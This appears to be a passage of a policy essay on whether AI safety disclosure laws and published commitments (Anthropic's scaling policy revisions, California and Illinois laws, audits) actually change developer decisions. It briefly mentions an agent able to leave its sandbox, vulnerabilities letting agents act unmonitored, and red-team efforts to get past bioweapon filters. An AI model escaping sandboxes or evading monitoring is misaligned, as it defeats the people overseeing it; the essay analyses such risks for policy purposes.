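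OpenAI would have had good reasons to do all this even without publicity. An agent that can leave its sandbox can damage OpenAI's own systems or attack another company, which might sue. Fear of publicity may have made the pause longer or the repairs more thorough, but neither account shows that it did. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so anyone who relied on the announcement learned about the decision three weeks too late to object.

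There is somewhat better evidence that a few expert reviewers prompted a developer to make changes. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that had investigated the July attack, also reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, although The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. These reviewers could examine the system itself, which the public could not, so the episode is better evidence for giving experts access than for publishing system cards.

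Anthropic's delay in November is a cleaner test because Amodei said no incident caused it. On 30 November he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

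*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the delay, also proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken towards them. A company that asks legislators for stricter rules looks insincere if it won't follow them itself, so Anthropic probably did care how its conduct would look. But it chose this publicity, and it could have met its legal disclosure duties without delaying anything. Amodei called the delays costly.

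All three pauses therefore have plausible explanations that don't involve a duty to disclose. A duty might still have helped, for example by making managers expect that a later incident would become public. But the pauses are weak evidence for the telltale heart effect, and an assessor shouldn't attribute them to a disclosure law just because it was in force at the time.

### When a promise becomes expensive

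The history of Anthropic's safety framework is more revealing, because the company published the framework partly to put pressure on itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards it would require.

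Anthropic says it hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. By its own account, this worked. To meet its published standard on chemical and biological weapons, it developed more accurate classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) and activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

This is probably the best evidence that publishing a commitment changed a frontier developer's behaviour, since Anthropic can connect a particular safeguard with a particular promise. However, Anthropic is assessing itself, and a strict unpublished policy might also have forced staff to build the filters, though publication adds the risk of public embarrassment if Anthropic breaks its promise.

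In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge when it issued Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It gave several reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
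- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped they would help to impose safeguards that a single company couldn't manage.
- **Later safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone.** The research organisation RAND had described protection of model weights against the most capable states as "currently not possible".
- **A pause by one company might make things worse.** Developers with weaker protections would then set the pace.

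These are serious reasons, and Anthropic revised the policy openly before it reached the levels it thought it couldn't meet. But the revision also shows that a published promise can bind a company very little. Anthropic kept the pledge while it could meet it at what it calls reasonable cost, and rewrote it when it expected the cost to rise. In the formula, *q* was 1 because Anthropic announced the change itself, and it evidently decided that it could bear the criticism.

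In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always described the policy as a "living document", which is a fair defence against the charge of deception but also gave people reason to trust the pledge less from the start.

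Some later changes might be responses to these critics. In April Anthropic clarified that it might pause even in circumstances the policy doesn't list, and gave its public-interest trust the power to ask for an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic doesn't mention criticism as a reason for either change, and it hasn't restored the pledge. In November it delayed its next model even though the pledge was no longer in place.

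### Openness without a duty

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell between 2024 and 2025, to 40.69, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the state of transparency as generally poor. If public comparison made companies more open, scores should rise over time.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less, because the researchers designed new indicators for 2025. Of the 23 companies they contacted, only seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers prepared six more. The researchers may have missed information that those six companies would have known where to find, although companies could respond to their initial scores. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a high score was possible, at least for a company that isn't competing to build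 the most capable models.

Even if the decline is real, the index measures openness, not safety. It also covers a period before California's law applied, when a company worried about how readers would react could often just publish less. A manager who fears that people will notice a bad result can improve the model or withhold the result. Withholding it is usually easier, which is a good argument for compulsory disclosure.

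### What staff can hold a company to

Unlike most outside readers, a safety researcher at a developer can often see test results before a release, understand them, and talk to the people who will decide. She usually can't stop a release herself, but she can argue against it, report a breach or resign. A published commitment helps her, as it helps a campaign, because it is easier to show that a developer broke a promise than that its model is dangerous.

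Anthropic promises to share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives their complaint, which matters if they suspect an executive. Anthropic also promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

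Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy entitled all staff with regular security clearance to see the unredacted report. Most of them now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says that as the company grows, some information has become too sensitive to share so widely. The change may be sensible for security, but fewer people can now check what the public version omits.

California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report violations to the attorney general, if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Breaking a published framework counts as a violation, so these employees can report a broken promise with legal protection. But Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. An employee or assessor has to check which document contains a promise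 before assuming that California can enforce it.

The February revision also made the promises harder for staff to use. Under the old policy, an employee could ask whether a required safeguard was ready. Much of the new policy depends on whether Anthropic has made a "strong argument" that it has contained a risk, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually judge that. An employee can still show that a report was late or that Anthropic didn't mention a redaction, but it will be much harder to show that an argument wasn't strong enough. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit because it examines procedure, not outcomes.

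Outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff reports change decisions. If Anthropic substantiates a report involving a serious safety risk, it must tell its board but can choose whether to tell the public. A case in which a report led the company to delay a model or add a safeguard would be good evidence that published commitments influence decisions through staff.

### Rivals as readers

Competitors have the expertise to understand a risk report, and under Anthropic's revised policy their disclosures can affect what Anthropic does. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

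| What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
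| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Disclosure by a rival can therefore make Anthropic more or less cautious. Suppose Anthropic is delaying a highly capable model because it believes it is well ahead. If a rival publishes a system card showing that it has nearly caught up, Anthropic's promise to delay lapses. The promise can also lapse if the rival publishes nothing, because Anthropic lacks clear evidence that the rival is behind. The promise is most likely to hold when rivals publish convincing evidence that their models are weak, which companies looking for customers and investors rarely want to do.

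The promise to match careful competitors is also fragile because it requires strong evidence about every one of them. In a hypothetical case with four competitors, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of publishing convincing evidence of its safety, the chance that all four do so is only about 24 per cent. One secretive company can prevent the promise from taking effect, even if the other three are careful and open.

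A developer can also use its rivals' carelessness to justify its own decisions. Anthropic's policy allows it to argue that its models add little risk because other companies' models already pose so much. If this argument is a major part of a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report has to compare Anthropic with its competitors, and both the board and the trust have to approve it. This makes the reasoning visible, but a truthful report about a rival's poor safeguards could still help Anthropic justify continuing.

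Disclosure can also spread good practice. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies have since introduced filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. This timing fits Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top", although the other companies might have taken these steps anyway. Companies that copy each other's commitments can also follow each other in weakening them, and thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

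### How a developer can look safer than it is

Shen and colleagues use "outcome gap" to mean the distance between complying with a transparency rule and changing behaviour in the way people need. They cite research on "transparency-washing", in which a technology company's disclosures give the illusion of substantive change. Some manufacturers cut their reported pollution by revising their estimates, and an AI developer can similarly improve its documents without improving its models.

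The simplest method is to make a promise that nobody can show the company has broken. A promise to make a "significant effort" is nearly impossible to check, whereas a promise to publish a report every six months is easy to check but does little by itself to contain a risk. An assessor can test a promise by trying to describe an event that would clearly break it. If she can't, the promise probably won't restrain the company much.

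A developer that writes its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. The July revision clarified that overall progress must accelerate for the research threshold to be crossed. If AI research would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools prevented the slowdown, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, even though progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without them.

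Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. The revision may well be an honest refinement. But the threshold also determines when a model counts as "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic's promises about competitors and some of its promises about external review apply. An assessor should check whether a revision came just as a model was approaching the old threshold, and whether the model would have crossed it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a change log, which lets an assessor start checking.

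Redaction lets a developer leave out the least comfortable details. Anthropic can redact a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and its list of reasons isn't exhaustive. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. Unless the trust asks for one earlier, a full external review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether a report meets this description.

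A developer can choose favourable tests, and hiring outside evaluators only partly solves this problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. A company could ask an evaluator to test only the model's safest version, or agree to publication only after the model's release. Readers might then see an independent organisation's name without learning about these limits.

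Finally, a developer can set itself easy goals and announce that it has met them. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026, to develop an internal method for getting round the company's filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find weaknesses at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic declared success on 6 October, about three months early.

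The early finish could mean that the public goal motivated people, or that the goal was too easy. Anthropic said beforehand that it was only moderately confident of succeeding, which is some evidence that the goal wasn't too easy. But Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the bounty that served as the benchmark, and graded the result itself. The achievement would be more convincing if an outside group had compared the two sets of weaknesses, or if Anthropic had also missed some of its public goals and said so.

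## What to do when disclosure reaches no decision

If an assessor can't complete the sentence about who will choose between A and B, the remedy depends on which part is missing. When a reader has a decision but gets the information too late or in a form she can't use, the developer can fix the document. When somebody else has the decision, the information can go to that person instead. When nobody has it, lawmakers can create one and assign it to somebody. If even well-informed decisions would leave too much danger, lawmakers can stop relying on disclosure and impose a standard or a ban. These remedies get harder to enact in roughly that order, so it makes sense to rule out the easy ones first.

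### Repairing the document

European officials can restrict a model, but they may not receive its Model Report until the day of release. If developers had to deliver the report three weeks earlier, officials could use their existing powers before anyone outside the company had the model.

Another way to repair a disclosure is to change its format. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should help researchers compare reports, but only if the companies ran similar tests, which the Act doesn't require.

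Repairs to disclosure cost little and need no new powers, and the mine-safety study suggests they can work. But they only help readers who can act on what they read. In the mine-safety case, the investors and directors who read the mine owners' financial reports could already sell shares or spend more on safety.

An assessor can ask whether anyone would act differently if a perfect document arrived in time. If not, rewriting the real one is a waste of effort. Weil and colleagues found that some transparency policies improve over time while others decay into "costly and irrelevant disclosure exercises". The ones that improve tend to have groups that defend them, or companies that gain a competitive advantage from what they disclose, and a report without readers is unlikely to have either.

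### Sending the information to someone else

To the extent that American mortgage disclosure worked, it worked through regulators who reviewed bank mergers rather than through borrowers. At an AI developer, the reader who makes the decision is often the company's own board, which can delay a release and can see details that would be dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside auditors give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and that everyone else get a summary or a redacted version.

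The main drawback is that outsiders can't see whether a private reader acted on the disclosure. A board also shares the company's financial interest in releasing the model, so it may read a worrying result and still let the release go ahead.

Lawmakers can also choose the right reader for a disclosure but give that reader too little information. Illinois will require an annual audit of each large developer, and the state's attorney general, who can sue over violations, will receive the audit report. But the developer redacts it first, and the Act gives the attorney general no right to see the full text. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, yet it gives officials no way to obtain them. California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request,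 according to the California Legislature's summary. Illinois could adopt the same rule without giving anyone a new power over developers.

Redirecting information only works if someone has the power to make the relevant decision. None of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous.

### Creating a decision

The most direct way to create a decision that disclosure can affect is to set conditions for release. A law can require an official's approval, or it can forbid the release of a model that doesn't meet some condition. Either way, a bad test result could block the release. An approving official would need staff who understand the tests as well as the developer does, and would sometimes delay a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

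A law can also hold developers to thresholds they set themselves. Illinois, like California, will penalise a company that breaks its own safety framework. This approach uses the developer's knowledge of its models and doesn't need an official's approval, but a developer that expects to fail can rewrite the threshold. Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring a wait of, say, six months before any weaker threshold takes effect, or by applying the old threshold to every model already in testing.

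Governments can also create a decision as customers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments demand audits from their AI suppliers, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A purchasing department needs no new regulatory power to refuse to buy. However, it has no influence over models that a developer uses only internally, and it may want a capable model more than a cautious one, as the dispute over military use of Claude showed.

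Compulsory insurance would give the decision to an underwriter. Brundage and colleagues propose a limited version, in which government contracts would require frontier developers to carry explicit cover for AI risks. If a law required such cover of every developer, an insurer could stop a release by refusing to provide it. The required amount would be hard to set. Nobody sells full cover for a catastrophe, so requiring it would amount to a ban, but if the law required much less, the insurer would have no financial reason to care about most of the damage.

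### What the new audit rules oblige anyone to do

An audit makes a developer's claims more believable, but that reduces risk only if somebody who believed the claims would act on them. Illinois is the only state so far to require audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

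To keep the auditor independent, neither she nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and her fee can't depend on the result. She sees unredacted documents, although the developer can ban copying and require her to read them on its premises. She reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency requirements, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. She also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

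The Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit largely checks whether the company kept its promises and doesn't test whether they are adequate. A company that promises little may therefore get a clean report more easily than one that promises a lot. The Act doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations or the attorney general to respond to a bad report.

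The audit does help with one decision, whether to sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In Illinois, the attorney general will get a yearly list of deviations, even if the developer has redacted parts of it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

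California has instead regulated the auditors, through two laws passed in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", using criteria due by 2028. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits will have to register from 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that auditors give their reports to the companies they audit, and that the state can remove auditors from the register for misconduct. Neither law penalizes a company for ignoring an auditor's findings.

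California developers don't have to hire an auditor, and the text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any such requirement. The designated verifiers must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law doesn't require them.

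Under SB 813, an audit can affect a court's decision. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives a developer some reason to get an audit and fix what it reveals. But a developer that expects a bad result may avoid an audit because the findings could come up at trial.

The first version of SB 813 had stronger consequences. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that private certifiers could have withdrawn a model's certificate. In injury lawsuits, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. A developer whose model lost its certificate would therefore have lost valuable legal protection. But the presumption would also have made it harder for victims to win if the certifier had been too lenient, so it is not clear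 that California was worse off when legislators removed it.

Congress may follow Illinois. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license verifiers and require large developers to hire them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing should improve the quality of audits, but it would not settle what happens when an audit finds problems.

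The White House accord of September 2026 leaves more to the companies. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reports that he called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A board committee could delay a model after a bad audit, since boards already have that power. The accord may bring the audit's findings to the committee's attention, but it creates no legal duty to act on them.

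Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, as the Indian news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators have a big advantage over annual auditors because they can learn of a problem while the company is still deciding what to do. The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI suggests that a developer may fix what embedded evaluators find. But access doesn't give evaluators a veto, and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

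A developer could make the promise much stronger by putting it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. For example, it could commit not to release a model while an embedded evaluator has an unresolved objection about a safeguard. California's attorney general could then sue if the developer released the model anyway.

| Arrangement | Who learns of a bad finding | Must anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|
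| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer; attorney general, emergency agency and public see a redacted version | No, but the attorney general may sue if it reveals a violation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company that hired the auditor | No, but a court may take the audit into account |
| White House accord | Outside auditor and the company | No legal duty |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators and the company | No legal duty, unless the company makes it part of its framework |

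### Replacing disclosure with a rule

Weil and colleagues advise governments to consider standards when they want a specific outcome, such as the adoption of certain safety practices. They suggest a ban when people would respond to disclosure differently and some responses would leave an unacceptable hazard, as in their example of mercury in food.

Disclosure often can't do enough about catastrophic AI risk even when most developers respond to it, because the least careful developer can matter more than the average one. Suppose a law leads five developers to disclose that their filters against biological weapons requests don't work, and four of them fix the filters. The law would be very successful by most measures, but somebody who wants help making a pathogen could still use the fifth company's model. A standard requiring all five to have working filters would deal with this directly, at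 least for developers within the law's reach.

The main argument against a standard is that nobody knows exactly what it should require. A standard needs an agreed measure just as disclosure does, and a bad measure does more damage when it is compulsory. A rule that no model may pose more than a certain probability of catastrophe would be impossible to apply. It would be more practical to require precautions that an inspector can check, such as a minimum level of security for model weights or a list of tests to complete before release.

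SB 1047 was broader and would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", according to LegiPlex's summary. The bill set no pass mark, although Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* describes it as a ban on models that failed defined safety tests. A developer would have had to judge for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and might have had to defend that judgement in court.

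SB 53 does not require a company that discovers a serious risk to reduce it unless the company's own framework requires it to. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a company could legally publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The group quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it selected models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. That is a reasonable objection to the bill's threshold, but SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them. New York made a change similar to California's when it replaced the original RAISE Act, which had barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

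### One failed test under two laws

Suppose that in March 2028 a company is about to release a model. Its filter is supposed to stop the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but expert testers get past it in 30 of 300 attempts. The company had hoped for no more than three. Fixing the filter would delay the release by two months and cost $50 million.

Under the Illinois law, a lot depends on what the company wrote in its framework. If it promised not to release a model until the filter passes, releasing it now is a violation. If it promised only to "consider test results", it can consider them and release the model anyway. It must summarise the failed test in its transparency report, but an auditor could truthfully find that it had complied.

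Even the stricter promise may not stop the release. The auditor might visit in November and report in December, and the company would then have 30 days to publish a redacted version. The attorney general might therefore read about the violation in January 2029, ten months after the release. The penalty for a first violation could be at most $1 million. If the company thinks releasing the model with a bad filter carries an expected loss of $25 million, it still saves a net $25 million by avoiding the delay. A fine would have to exceed $25 million to change the decision on money alone, and be larger still if the company thought it might escape detection.

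Under SB 1047, the same company would have had to assess before the release whether the failed test indicated an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. If it did, the release would have been illegal whatever the company had promised in its framework, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. This legal risk would have given the company's lawyers a good reason to read the test result in February.

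SB 1047 wouldn't have guaranteed a delay either. The company could have argued that the risk was reasonable because making a pathogen also takes laboratory skill, or because rival models were no safer. No official would have had to approve the release, and the attorney general might not have heard about the test in time. The bill would have required a decision based on the finding, but its effect would have depended heavily on how honestly the developer judged its own model.

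### Is disclosure owed even if it changes nothing?

All these remedies assume that disclosure should change a decision. Many people would object that a company that exposes others to the risk of a catastrophe owes them the truth even if it changes no decision. If a surgeon makes a serious mistake, she should tell the patient, even if no further treatment would help. By the same reasoning, people who live with a risk an AI developer created are entitled to know about it, and keeping it from them treats them as if they didn't matter.

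This objection also has more practical versions. Published reports leave a record that courts can use later, as may happen in California's case against OpenAI. They also help lawmakers write better rules, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends policies that generate evidence. Illinois law provides for this by requiring the state's emergency agency to report to legislators every year from 2029 and allowing it to recommend changes.

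The practical versions are compatible with targeted transparency theory, because judges and legislators are also readers who make decisions, only later. An assessor can still ask what they will need to know, which often differs from what a reader needs today. A court will want to know what the company knew on a particular date, so the company has to keep old versions and full test records. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but other redacted material for only five years. Five years may be too short if a lawsuit or a new law takes a decade to arrive.

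The argument from respect is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on any decision, present or future. If the purpose of the duty to disclose is to let people protect themselves, publishing a risk report doesn't fulfil that duty when they have no way to do so. If a developer tells a town's residents that its model might help cause a pandemic, it has not made them any safer or obtained their consent. It would be worse if the developer then defended itself by saying that everyone had known about the risk.

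But if the purpose of disclosure is to make the company answer for its conduct, publication may fulfil at least part of the duty. A surgeon's patient can reasonably want to know what happened and why, even if he can't do anything about it. People exposed to AI risk can want the same from a developer. This is a good reason to keep risk reports public even where no member of the public can usefully act on them, and to punish false statements in them. It isn't evidence that the reports reduce the risk, so a legislator who relies on this argument shouldn't also count the reports as a safeguard.

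Accountability also requires more than publishing a long document. A company that lists its tests but doesn't explain why it released a model after it failed one omits what people would most want to know. And if accountability includes accepting a penalty, someone must be able to impose it, so disclosure again needs a reader who can make a decision based on it.

An assessor who thinks the company owes a report for this reason can judge it by whether a reader could use it to complete a different sentence: "On this date the company chose A, although it knew X, because of Y." In the example of the failed filter, an ordinary reader should be able to learn from the report that the company released the model in March, that testers had got past the filter in one attempt out of ten, and why the company thought this was acceptable.
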